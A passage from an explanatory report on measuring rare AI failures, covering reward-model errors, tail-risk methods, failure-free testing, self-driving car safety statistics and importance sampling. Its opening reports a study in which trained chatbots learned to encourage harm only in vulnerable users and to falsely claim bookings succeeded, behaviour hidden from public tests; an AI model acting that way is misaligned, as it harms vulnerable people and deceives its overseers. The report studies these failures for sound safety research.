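encouragement only for the vulnerable 2%: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 1 = 1

The model that targets vulnerable users has the highest score. In the previous section's two-model example, catastrophes lowered the average slightly, but here the harm raises it.

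With 2% of users in the vulnerable group, the trained model scored no differently from the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests didn't contain the kinds of conversation in which the model had learned to behave badly. A random sample of 100 simulated users would include at least one vulnerable user 87% of the time, so the group is not hard to find in principle.

Williams and colleagues had mixed results when they tried to prevent the behaviour. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the public tests, so it looked safer than it was. Having OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming success and began to talk users out of booking, for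 example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The study's main weakness is that no real people took part. The researchers concede that some of the simulated feedback is unrealistic for most people, but argue that it only has to be realistic for a few. They found similar harmful behaviour after training Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, though these are still small by current standards. Paid raters would also be harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it.

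### Reward errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens if a few of a reward model's errors are enormous. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They split the reward model's score U into the true value V of an answer and an error X:

U = V + X

The result then depends on the tail of X. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Personal wealth is often heavy-tailed, while height is light-tailed, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person.

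Kwa and colleagues proved that the usual penalty on Kullback-Leibler (KL) distance from the starting model can fail when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. A model can then get an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL distance, yet give answers no better on average than the starting model's.

For example, suppose the starting model's answers score above t with probability 1/t², so one in a million scores above 1,000. A model that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the starting model, has an average score at least about 10 points higher. Its KL distance from the starting model is about 0.08.

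A model can get the same gain from answers that score above a million, which the starting model gives once in a trillion tries. It needs to give them only once in 100,000 answers, which lowers the KL distance to about 0.00015. With a light tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), the distance would be about 10 in both cases, and the penalty would work as intended.

Someone who read 10,000 answers from the second model would probably see none of the extreme ones, even though they account for the whole rise in the average reward. "Catastrophic" here means that training brings no real improvement. The proof applies whether the extreme answers are gibberish or dangerous.

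Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text fragments and 16,000 strings written by a chatbot, and searched for strings with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. If a model used the best string from the search 1% of the time, its KL distance would be about 13 and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. They also proved that the true value can keep rising as developers relax the penalty if the errors are light-tailed. This result holds only if the errors are unrelated to the true value, which they doubt is the case in practice. The heavy-tail result shows only that bad models with high scores exist. Training might not find them, and a cap on the reward would rule them out.

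Two years later, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replaced the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence. In its order-2 version, this distance is

log of the average of (new probability / old probability)²

where the average runs over the starting model's answers. Squaring makes it expensive to turn a one-in-a-trillion answer into a one-in-100,000 answer. In the example above, the distance is about 4.6 for both models, so more extreme answers no longer come cheaper. Zhang and colleagues proved that a fixed limit on this distance also limits the rise in the average reward for a broad family of heavy tails, though not for tails as heavy as 1/t².

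They tested the idea by training a small language model with a deliberately distorted reward. They raised the reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping each score's sign, which preserves the ranking of answers but makes the extremes much larger. They used a stronger reward model as a proxy for true quality. With the KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties, the stronger model's score usually rose and levelled off.

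In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the heavy tail occurred naturally. They trained a model to find sequences of text fragments that exploit a reward model's tendency to give some nonsense very high scores. These scores again diverged from those of a second reward model, used to estimate quality, under the KL penalty but not under the Rényi penalty. But the second reward model is an imperfect measure of quality, and neither experiment counted harmful answers.

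The same problem arises without any training if software generates several answers and shows the user the one that a reward model scores highest. The more answers it generates, the more likely it is to pick one that the reward model has overrated. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the shape of the upper tail of the scores for each prompt and chooses more cautiously when high scores are plentiful. It did better than fixed selection rules in tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

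### Controlling the tail directly

Other researchers have tried to control bad outcomes directly. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) filter a model's answers, without changing the model, to keep a tail measure such as CVaR (the average over the worst share of cases) below a chosen target.

People rate the harmfulness of several answers to each prompt in a set, and an automatic scorer rates the same answers. For each cut-off, the method keeps the answers that the scorer rates below it and records the worst human rating among them for each prompt. It then calculates the CVaR of these worst ratings across the prompts and adds a margin for sampling error. It picks the highest cut-off at which the result is within the target, as long as the result is also within the target at every lower cut-off. In use, the software draws answers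 until one scores below the chosen cut-off.

With enough rated prompts, this method meets the target with a chosen probability, such as 95%, even if the automatic scorer is poor. A poor scorer makes the method slower because the software has to reject more answers.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts that can elicit toxic language, with 40 answers to each from Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model. In place of human ratings, they used scores from Detoxify, a program that detects toxic text. They set the cut-off on 60% of the prompts and checked it on the rest. The tail averages stayed within their targets, and the method needed fewer draws when the automatic scorer agreed better with the Detoxify scores.

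The tails in this test were the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of prompts, so a harm that affected one prompt in 10,000 would hardly change them. The guarantee also applies only to prompts from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, so a filter calibrated on one group of users may not protect another.

The risk-sensitive preference games of Horwitz and colleagues change the training itself. In an ordinary preference game, a model's answers compete with answers from a copy of itself, and training raises the average chance of winning. Suppose one answer beats each of four opposing answers 70% of the time, while another beats three of them 90% of the time and the fourth only 10% of the time. Both average 70%, but CVaR over the worst quarter of opposing answers is 70% for the first answer and 10% for the second, so training on CVaR favours the first.

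The previous section reported that the best of the resulting models had a lead on the worst eighth of randomly chosen prompts. That lead was smaller on prompts linked to known safety problems. On the worst eighth of prompts with the most severe violations, the model won 60.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the best model trained on the mean. On prompts with milder violations, the figures were 53.6% and 50.8%.

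The other versions gave less consistent results. Horwitz and colleagues compared five risk-trained models with a mean-trained one on four types of prompt, this time using the worst quarter. The risk-trained models did worse in 7 of the 20 comparisons, by up to 4.7 points. A language model judged which answers people would prefer, and another model judged harm, so both sets of results depend on automatic judges.

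The main experiments also define the tail by the opposing answers that are hardest to beat, which need not be the most harmful ones. The method could instead give extra weight to groups of raters, which might help with the hidden minority of harmed users. Horwitz and colleagues tried a version with groups, but they defined the groups by level of severity rather than kind of person, and it did slightly worse than their main method. The tests also used only 100 prompts of each type, too few to measure one-in-10,000 failures.

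## How much failure-free testing is needed

A model that gets through 100 prompts without a failure may still have a failure probability of nearly 3%. A failure-free test can only set an upper limit on the likely failure rate, and that limit depends on the number of trials.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each trial fails with the same probability p, whatever happens in the others. One trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, so n trials in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that a clean record leaves plausible, set this probability to 5%:

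(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability after n trials without failure is about 3/n. After 10,000 such trials, the bound is 3 in 10,000. Lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million failure-free trials. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

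The 95% confidence level means that if p were above 3/n, the test would be failure-free less than 5% of the time. The probability that p is below 3/n is a different quantity, and calculating it requires first stating how probable each value of p was before the test.

Under this rule, a developer needs three days' worth of failure-free test messages to show that a system fails less than once a day on average. ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion messages a day, so its test would require 7.5 billion messages.

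A test that allows no failures rejects many systems whose true failure probability is below the limit. A system at half the limit has only a 22% chance of passing, and one at a tenth of the limit still fails about a quarter of the time. The tester can continue after one failure, but the bound is then about 4.7/n, so the test must be 58% longer to meet the same limit.

### Measuring a rare failure

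An upper bound on the failure probability is enough to decide whether to release a system. To tell whether a change has reduced that probability by a third, evaluators need to estimate it, which takes far more trials.

With direct sampling, the standard error of the estimate is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Dividing by p gives the relative error, and for small p

relative error ≈ 1/√(np)

Here np is the expected number of failures, so the precision depends on how many failures the tester sees. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 100 failures. If the failure probability is one in a million, that means 100 million trials, about 33 times as many as the failure-free test needs.

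If each answer takes one second to generate, 1,000 machines could produce 100 million answers in about 28 hours. If each trial is instead a six-hour run of an AI agent, the same number of trials would take those machines about 68 years. Importance sampling can reduce the number of trials needed by concentrating on dangerous cases.

### The miles needed to test a self-driving car

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this arithmetic to cars in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the human one. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would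 need 12.5 years to cover it. Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles when the report was published.

The requirement is much lower for more common events and much higher for more ambitious claims.

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
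| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If the cars were only 5% safer than people, demonstrating the difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

These figures are based on the assumptions that the risk is the same on every mile, that what happens on one mile doesn't affect the next, and that the human rate is known and fixed. In fact, the human rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. Kalra and Paddock point out that allowing for uncertainty in this rate would raise the required mileage further. They conclude that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars and would also need other methods.

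### What Waymo's record can and cannot resolve

Ten years later, Waymo has almost reached the first figure in the table. The company, which runs a robotaxi service in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from its published crash reductions.

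| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The mileage is ample for estimating the reductions in injuries and airbag deployments. It is also enough to show a reduction in serious crashes, but that estimate is less precise. With only three such crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the human rate is exactly right.

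Only the comparison of death rates remains unresolved. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo would fall just short of showing, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher than the human rate. With one death, the upper bound on its rate would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. Even a car that caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would have only a 55% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

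The same problem appears when the data are divided by city. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, a reduction of 100%, but it had driven only 8.6 million miles there. By the rule of three, its rate could still be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Waymo also had none in Los Angeles, but over 67 million miles. That is much stronger evidence, because the bound is 0.045 against a human rate of 0.15. Some kinds of crash are also too rare to compare. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, which is not a statistically significant difference from the expected 13.

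An independent study also found a lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, at 1.28 versus 4.06 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

These results may not hold on other roads. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where it has driven relatively little, and its cities get hardly any snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

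### Why testing alone cannot establish extreme reliability

Software engineers faced this problem long before robotaxi testing began. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered systems, such as aircraft controls, whose chance of failing on a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. A system that just met this limit would fail about once in 10 billion hours. If engineers ran 10,000 copies continuously, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

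Engineers may still face an impractically long wait if they fix bugs as they find them and extrapolate the improvement, a method known as reliability growth modelling. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

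Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. A system that handles one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, would need only 1.3 years of testing. Chatbots partly fit this exception, since developers can run thousands of copies at once. But a person or program must check each answer, which, as Butler and Finelli noted, often makes testing slower than normal operation.

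Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, also published in 1993, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief and updates it with evidence. Suppose that a program has run for a time T without failure. If prior beliefs contribute almost nothing, a simple case of their formula gives

chance of no failure during a further time t = T / (T + t)

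After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is therefore only 50%. The engineer can be 99% confident only about the next 10 hours.

They suggested designing the surroundings so that nobody depends on complex software being extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines, for example, did not allow engineers to assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate backup systems.

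In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. This shifts the doubt to questions such as whether the test software is realistic and whether correct answers are judged reliably. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, saying that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

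### What prior evidence can save

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) showed how much this knowledge can reduce the 275 million miles of failure-free driving that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, doesn't require an assessor to specify how probable every possible fatality rate is. In their main example, the assessor states how confident they are that the car meets an engineering goal of one hundredth of the human fatality rate, and gives the lowest rate any car could achieve. Many prior beliefs fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim. If no deaths occur in testing, that prior puts all the probability of missing the goal on a fatality rate just above a human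 driver's, which is the hardest unsafe rate to detect.

Suppose the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal. That is odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the test must multiply the odds by 2.1. A car that meets the goal has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, while a car with the human fatality rate has a 47% chance. Driving that far without a death therefore multiplies the odds by 99/47, or 2.1, so the test takes a quarter of the original distance.

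If the assessor is only 10% confident at the start, the odds are 1 to 9. Failure-free testing must multiply those odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

The reduction in testing therefore depends on being 90% confident, before any road test, that the car is 100 times as safe as a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simple safety systems, such as one that stops the car. Engineers can check these systems by conventional methods because they don't use machine learning. A language-model developer would need comparable evidence. A high score on a preference test would not provide it, but a simple program that blocks an agent from deleting files might.

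With these prior beliefs, the method also cannot support a claim stronger than the engineering goal, no matter how many failure-free miles are driven. Deaths can greatly increase the number of miles needed. In an example with 43 deaths, the optimistic assessor needs 79 billion miles to support a rate 20% below the human one, while someone who began by treating all rates as equally likely needs about 6 billion.

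### What must stay the same

All these calculations depend on three assumptions. The first is that the trials are independent. Suppose a developer collects 3 million harmless answers by sending 3,000 prompts 1,000 times each. If the model has a fault that always appears on certain prompts, the repetitions add nothing, and the bound is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. The bound would be one in a million only if the fault were spread evenly over all prompts. Failures shared by many copies of a model also violate the assumption.

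The environment must also stay the same. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that test cases should appear with the same probabilities as in real use. If a model fails only on questions about drug doses, and these make up 1% of the test but 10% of real use, its failure probability in use will be ten times what the test measured.

When the environment changes, old evidence may keep some of its value. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven through the winter and continues into summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter and 80% confident that the car meets a strict target in each season. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. More winter driving eventually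 makes almost no difference, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is as safe.

The last assumption, that the system itself doesn't change, is the hardest to satisfy for software that developers revise every few weeks.

### What an update does to the evidence

After an update, the trial count for the rule of three restarts at zero because the earlier trials tested a different system. Those trials can be included only if someone can justify carrying the evidence over. For a chatbot, even a new system prompt, such as the one OpenAI gave GPT-4o in April 2025, is an update.

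Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles a new version of a car would need to drive without a death if the old version had already driven 69 million without one. The new version needs none if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old one, about 19 million if the assessor is 99% sure, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% sure.

That last figure is well over the 69 million that the old version needed, because the assessor was 90% confident that the old version met the engineering goal but believes only that the new version is probably no worse. A very long failure-free record for the old version can even increase the miles the new one needs, because the better the old version looks, the more room there is for the new one to be worse than it and fail to meet the standard.

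If a system fails during its final test and engineers repair the fault, they must decide whether to restart the count of clean trials. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) recounts a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that keeping the failure on the record and assuming the repair changed nothing is more cautious than restarting. If all failure probabilities are considered equally likely before testing, it takes about 99,000 clean trials to be 99% confident that the next 1,000 uses will be free of failures. With one failure on the record, it takes about 198,500 trials in total, including those before the failure. However late in the original test the failure occurs, more trials remain than if the engineers had restarted the count.

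Repairs can also introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large programs eventually stop improving, because each fix is as likely to make them worse as better. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that every new version of a self-driving car's software needs some road testing.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, which gives it enough data for the comparisons above. The result is an average over many versions, weighted towards recent ones because the fleet has grown, so it can't show that the latest release is as safe as the average. If a new release drove 10 million miles without a serious crash, the upper bound on its rate would be 0.3 per million miles, still above the human rate of 0.21. Waymo therefore relies on separate tests and approval criteria to decide whether each release is ready.

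Developers can also limit the harm while evidence about a new version accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company starts with a limited deployment and uses each period of safe operation to justify the next stage. The risk to the first users is still poorly measured, but fewer people are exposed to it.

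## Importance sampling and its use in testing self-driving cars

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare failure from a test in which failures are common. The tester runs dangerous situations far more often than they occur in reality, then weights each failure to correct for this. Engineers have mostly applied the method to simulated driving, because they can choose the traffic in a simulator but not on a public road.

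Suppose one drive in 1,000 is foggy. A tester runs 1,000 simulated drives and puts fog in half of them. Fog is now 500 times as common as in reality, so each foggy drive gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. Each clear drive gets a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. If the car crashes on 20 of the foggy drives and none of the clear ones, the estimated crash probability is 20 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 4 in 100,000. With direct sampling, the tester would need an average of 25,000 drives to see one crash.

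A single crash in clear weather would have added about 0.002 to the estimate, 50 times as much as the 20 foggy crashes combined. Importance sampling works well when failures happen where the tester expects them, but its estimates can be badly wrong when failures happen elsewhere.

### The estimator and its error

Let f(x) be the probability of situation x under the reference distribution, and g(x) its probability under the altered distribution, called the proposal distribution. The importance weight is w(x) = f(x)/g(x). Let I(x) be 1 if the system fails in situation x and 0 if it doesn't. The tester draws n situations from g, and the estimate is the average of weight times failure indicator:

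estimate of p = (1/n) × [w(x₁)I(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)I(xₙ)]

This estimate is correct on average, or unbiased, because g cancels:

sum of g(x) × [f(x)/g(x)] × I(x) = sum of f(x) × I(x) = p

For continuous quantities such as speed, an integral replaces the sum. The cancellation requires g(x) to be above zero wherever a failure can happen. For example, a tester who never simulates clear weather will learn nothing about crashes that happen in it.

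The proposal does affect the variance, which is

(1/n) × [average of w(x)² × I(x) over draws from g, minus p²]

Cancelling g once more gives a simpler form. If W stands for the average weight of the failures that occur under the reference distribution, then

relative error = √((W/p − 1)/n)

In direct sampling every weight is 1, so W is 1 and the formula gives 1/√(np) for small p. A good proposal distribution makes W much smaller.

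The error is zero when W equals p, its lowest possible value. The tester would reach this value by drawing from the reference distribution restricted to failures, g*(x) = f(x)I(x)/p. Every draw would then be a failure with weight p, and one draw would give the exact answer. But writing down this ideal proposal requires already knowing p and which situations cause failures, so testers look for a proposal that comes close to it.

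### The tail of a normal distribution

A standard normal variable, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, exceeds 5 with a probability of about 2.9 in 10 million. Estimating this probability with a relative error of 10% takes about 350 million draws with direct sampling.

Now take as the proposal a normal distribution with the same spread but centred at 5. The weight is the ratio of the two bell curves:

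w(x) = exp(12.5 − 5x)

About half of the draws exceed 5. A draw at exactly 5 has a weight of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, and a draw at 6 has a weight of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The average of w²I is e²⁵ times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 10, or about 5.5 × 10⁻¹³. That is 6.7 times p², so the relative error is √(5.7/n), and a relative error of 10% takes about 570 draws. Importance sampling reduces the number of draws needed by a factor of about 600,000.

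The gain depends on where the tester centres the proposal. The tester needs about 6,000 draws with a centre of 3 but about 46,000 with a centre of 8, even though nearly every draw from the second proposal is a failure. Most real failures lie just above 5, where the second proposal yields few draws and the weights are large. A high share of failures in the test therefore doesn't prove that a proposal is good.

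### The cross-entropy method

In the normal example, anyone can see where the failures are. In a driving simulator the tester has to find them, and the usual tool is the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in the 1990s. The tester first chooses a family of possible proposals, such as normal distributions with adjustable centres. The method then looks for the member of the family with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the ideal proposal:

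divergence = average over real failures of ln(g*(x)/g(x))

Only g can change, so minimising the divergence means maximising the average of ln g(x) over failures. This is the same calculation as fitting a distribution to a data set of failures.

1. Draw a batch of situations from the current proposal, which at the start is the reference distribution, and simulate them.
2. Rank the runs by a severity score, a continuous measure of how close each came to failure. Keep the worst 1%, or all the real failures if there are more of those.
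3. Give each of these runs its importance weight, and find the member of the family that fits the weighted runs best.
4. Repeat with the new proposal until it stops changing much.
5. Fix the proposal, draw a fresh sample from it and calculate the estimate.

With a severity score, the search can start before anyone has seen a failure. In the normal example, the worst 1% of a large first batch lies above 2.33 and has a mean of 2.67, which becomes the new centre. In the second batch, the worst 1% lies above 4.99, just below the failure threshold, and its weighted mean is about 5.18. Most draws in the third batch are near or above 5, and the centre settles at 5.19. With 10,000 draws in each batch, the search takes 30,000 draws, far more than the 570 in the final sample but far fewer than 350 million.

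### Cars that cut in

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, applied importance sampling to one dangerous situation, in which a human driver changes lanes in front of an automated car. They had data on 403,581 lane changes that cars with recording equipment had captured in ordinary driving around Ann Arbor, Michigan. The gap between the two cars was closing in about 174,000 of these lane changes, which formed the reference distribution.

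The researchers described each lane change with three numbers: the speed of the car cutting in, the distance between the two cars, and the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. They fitted standard curves to the distance and the time to collision. The test car was a computer model with adaptive cruise control and an emergency braking system based on a 2011 Volvo's.

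For conflicts, in which the test car came too close to the other car, the cross-entropy search mainly shortened the distance between them. For crashes, it mainly shortened the time to collision, which triggers the emergency brake. Each test ended when the 80% confidence interval extended no more than 20% either side of the estimate.

| Event | Miles of ordinary driving needed | Simulated miles with importance sampling | Ratio |
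|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

Importance sampling accounts for only part of these ratios. For conflicts, it took 364 simulated lane changes, compared with 5,900 for direct sampling, a 16-fold reduction. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from simulating only the lane changes and leaving out the rest of the 7.6 miles an ordinary driver covers for each such lane change. Direct sampling could leave out that driving too.

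The next year, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, improved the curves by cutting each variable's range into pieces and fitting each piece separately. The many ordinary lane changes determine the shape of a single curve fitted to all the data, so that curve may fit the rare, dangerous ones poorly. Fitting in pieces also let the cross-entropy search change the share of draws from each piece as well as the shape of that piece's curve.

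The estimated probability of a crash was 7.4 in 10 million lane changes. Reaching the same precision as before took an average of 7,840 simulations with the piecewise model and 12,320 with single curves, while direct sampling would have taken about 55 million. Each simulation covers one lane change in all three methods, so none of the piecewise model's 7,000-fold reduction comes from skipping the miles between lane changes. Finding the piecewise proposal distribution took another 24,000 simulations, and including them lowers the reduction to about 1,700-fold.

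If no failure turns up in one piece during a round, the fitting formula sets that piece's share of draws to zero for all later rounds. The estimate would then leave out any failures in that piece. Huang and colleagues avoided this by keeping each share above a small minimum, such as 1%.

Both studies cover a single type of crash, with three variables and a simplified car. They show that importance sampling can be very efficient for a small, well-understood problem, but testing a complete driving system in traffic is much harder.

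### A complete driving system in a simulator

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested complete driving systems, including the neural networks that interpret images. They built a realistic simulator of about 2 kilometres of Interstate 80 in California, with five other vehicles around the test car. Each rollout's severity score was its minimum time to collision, and the rollout counted as a failure if that time fell below a threshold of a fraction of a second.

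Neural networks trained to imitate drivers in recorded highway traffic controlled the other vehicles. The researchers trained several such networks and used the differences between them to define a distribution of driving styles. A random draw from the reference distribution set 404 numbers in the final layer of the driver network, along with each vehicle's position, direction and speed. The cross-entropy method could alter all of these within tight limits. It could move the average of each of the 404 numbers by no more than 0.01, which kept the driving reasonably humanlike and the importance weights manageable.

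Under the resulting proposal distribution, other vehicles surrounded the test car, and those behind it drove about 20% faster. Depending on the threshold, this produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as direct sampling. The estimates below are for the driving system that used camera images, in failures per 100,000 rollouts with standard errors. Each method used 50,000 rollouts.

| Minimum time to collision below | Direct sampling | Importance sampling |
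|---|---|---|
| 0.22 seconds | 11.3 ± 4.6 | 5.9 ± 1.8 |
| 0.23 seconds | 20.6 ± 6.2 | 13.0 ± 2.9 |
| 0.24 seconds | 43.2 ± 9.0 | 19.0 ± 3.1 |
| 0.25 seconds | 67.5 ± 11.3 | 45.2 ± 13.5 |

Importance sampling gives smaller standard errors than direct sampling in three of the four rows, but all four of its estimates are lower. Chance may explain this, since the errors are large and the same rollouts can be used for every threshold, so the four estimates may not be independent. A proposal distribution that missed some kinds of failure would also produce this pattern.

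The search can also use more rollouts than it saves. For a second driving system, which relied on laser measurements instead of images, the cross-entropy method used 100 rounds of 5,000 rollouts. A further 100,000 rollouts gave an estimate of 19.8 failures per million at the strictest threshold, with a standard error of 8.9. Direct sampling with all 600,000 rollouts would have given a standard error of about 4.5. For the camera-based system, the search used only 20,000 rollouts and saved more than that at the strictest threshold.

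Even when the search doesn't improve the estimate, it gives engineers a set of dangerous situations and the probability of each under the reference distribution, so they can fix the most likely ones first. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that this remains useful if the model of traffic is somewhat wrong, whereas the estimated failure probability is only as accurate as the model.

### Missing a kind of failure

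Suppose a system fails if a standard normal variable goes above 5 or below −4.5. The true failure probability is about 3.7 in a million, and 92% of failures are on the negative side. A tester who knows only about the positive side uses the proposal centred at 5 and makes 10,000 draws. The estimate will be close to 0.29 in a million, about 13 times too low, and the standard error calculated from the sample will be only about 2.4% of the estimate.

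The estimator is still unbiased, but only because its average includes huge estimates that are too rare to see in practice. Each draw has a chance of about one in 10²¹ of landing below −4.5, and a draw that did would have a weight of more than 10¹⁵. In a sample of 10,000, it would produce an estimated probability of over 100 billion.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove a general version of this. As both kinds of failure become rarer, the estimate approaches the probability of only the kind the proposal covers, while the error estimated from the sample stays moderate. Drawing more samples from the same proposal won't help unless the number is astronomically large.

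The cross-entropy method can itself produce such a proposal, because it estimates the divergence only from the failures it has found. If the first few rounds find more of one kind of failure, the next proposal moves towards that kind and finds even fewer of the other. Minimising the exact divergence should in principle prevent this, because the divergence averages over all real failures and becomes very large if g almost never draws some of them.

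The chosen family of distributions can also be too simple. If failures were equally common above 5 and below −5, the best single normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 would be centred at 0. This is the reference distribution, so using it would not reduce the number of samples needed. In practice, random differences between the two sides are likely to move the search towards one of them.

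Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, demonstrated the problem on a two-variable example with two separate regions of failure. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one region, and its estimates were about 50% too low, even though the error calculated from the sample was below 5% for most of the settings tested. A mixture of two normal distributions performed well, but the researchers knew in advance that there were two regions.

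The next simulation had an automated car follow a human driver who made 15 random changes in acceleration over 60 seconds. This time, the true crash probability was unknown. The single normal distribution gave stable estimates, but they were lower than those from a mixture of 64 normal distributions. Since missed failures make an estimate too low, the lower estimates were probably wrong, and the higher ones could be too low as well.

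Direct sampling can partly check an importance sampling estimate. In the example with thresholds of 5 and −4.5, a million ordinary draws would contain 3 or 4 failures on average, with only a 2.5% chance of none. The importance sampling estimate implies an average of 0.3, so a tester who saw three failures would know that something was wrong. The check becomes impractical when the missed failures are too rare for direct sampling to find.

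### How large a sample must be

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a rule for the number of draws. They proved that it has to be roughly

n ≈ exp(D)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the ideal proposal and the actual one, the same quantity that the cross-entropy method minimises. With many fewer draws the estimate is likely to be far too low, and with many more it will be close to the truth. The rule holds when the logarithms of the weights of real failures cluster around their average.

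For the normal tail above 5, the proposal centred at 5 has a D of about 1.6, so the threshold at which an estimate starts to have the right order of magnitude is about 5 draws. In direct sampling, D is ln(1/p), so the threshold is 1/p, or 3.5 million draws. In both cases, a relative error of 10% takes about 100 times as many draws.

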